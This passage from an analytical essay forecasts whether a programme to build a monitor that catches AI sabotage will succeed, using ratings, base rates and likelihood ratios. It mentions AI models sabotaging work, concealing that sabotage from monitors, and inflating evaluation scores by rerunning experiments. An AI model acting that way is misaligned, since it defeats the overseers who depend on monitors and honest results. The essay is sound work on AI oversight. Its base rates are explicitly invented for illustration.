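|---|---|
| A prototype has caught sabotage by a current AI model | +1 |
| An outside team designs and runs the final test | +1 |
| The team has money and computing time until the deadline | +1 |
| Computers can reliably check most of the team's progress | 0 |
| The method should still work on more capable models | -1 |
| **Total** | **+2** |

The total can range from -5 to +5, so +2 is moderately favourable. Suppose a score like this is twice as common among programmes that succeed as among those that fail, which is a likelihood ratio of 2. The forecast then depends on the reference class:

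| Reference class (invented base rate) | Odds before the score | Odds after the score | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software safety tools tested against known faults (70%) | 2.33 | 4.67 | 82% |
| First attempts to control a more capable system (20%) | 0.25 | 0.50 | 33% |

Two forecasters who agree on every rating could still differ by 49 percentage points if they put the programme in different classes. Raising the forecast from the 20% base rate to 82% would take a score with a likelihood ratio of about 19, almost as strong as an A from the Canadian inventors' centre in its best years. More careful rating is therefore unlikely to settle the disagreement. The forecasters would learn more by finding past cases that show which class the programme belongs to.

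The likelihood ratio is also an assumption. If favourable scores were equally common among successes and failures, the ratio would be 1 and the forecasts would stay at 70% and 20%. Nobody can say which figure is closer until someone has rated a set of safety programmes at their start and followed them to the end.

Public evidence from 2025 and 2026 helps with some of the ratings. On outside testing, Zvi's December 2026 newsletter, *AI #197*, mentions that OpenAI announced it would allow at least some form of embedded evaluators, meaning testers who work inside the company. That is a good sign, but a +1 should require a written agreement that lets the testers choose the test and publish the result. The Future of Life Institute's grades are less useful because they cover whole companies rather than single programmes.

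Checking progress gets a 0 in the example because the evidence is mixed. The outside team knows which tasks contain sabotage, so a computer can count how many the monitor catches. But if the company uses AI to develop the monitor, Epoch AI's test suggests the AI may inflate its scores by repeating experiments until one looks good. The team can reduce this risk by keeping some sabotage tasks hidden until the final test.

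The other ratings would be harder for an outsider. Rating the prototype requires published test results, and the budget may appear only in internal documents. No one can test the method on models that don't exist yet, though the record of older methods on newer models would help. A forecaster should mark these ratings "unknown" rather than 0, because a 0 would make a programme she knows almost nothing about look the same as one with thoroughly documented, middling prospects.

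The worst case may be that the monitor passes its test but misses sabotage by a later, more capable AI, which could lead the company to release something dangerous. If the monitor fails its test, the company loses $60 million but knows it has no working monitor. Suppose experts think that one in ten monitors that pass would miss such sabotage. The chance of false reassurance is then about 8% if the monitor has an 82% chance of passing, and about 3% if it has a 33% chance.

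A rule that vetoes any programme with more than a 5% chance of false reassurance would then reject the monitor on the more optimistic forecast and accept it on the pessimistic one. This perverse result occurs because the rule doesn't account for what the company would do if the programme were cancelled. If the company would release the AI with or without a monitor, cancelling the programme only removes a chance of catching sabotage. False reassurance matters much more if the company would otherwise wait for a monitor that passes.

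Basing the veto on the danger of AI in general would not help either, because it would not distinguish good AI safety programmes from bad ones. For example, a 1% limit on the risk of human extinction from AI would reject every programme if we used the specialists' median estimate from the 2022 tournament, and none if we used the superforecasters'.

It makes more sense to apply the veto to the AI's release. The company could refuse to release a model unless the chance of serious undetected sabotage is below a stated limit, and the monitor's test would be part of the evidence. Even if the monitor caught all 200 planted attempts, its true miss rate could still be as high as about 1.5%. With 1,000 real attempts a year, it could miss up to about 15, and more if the AI hides its own sabotage better than the sabotage it was told to commit.
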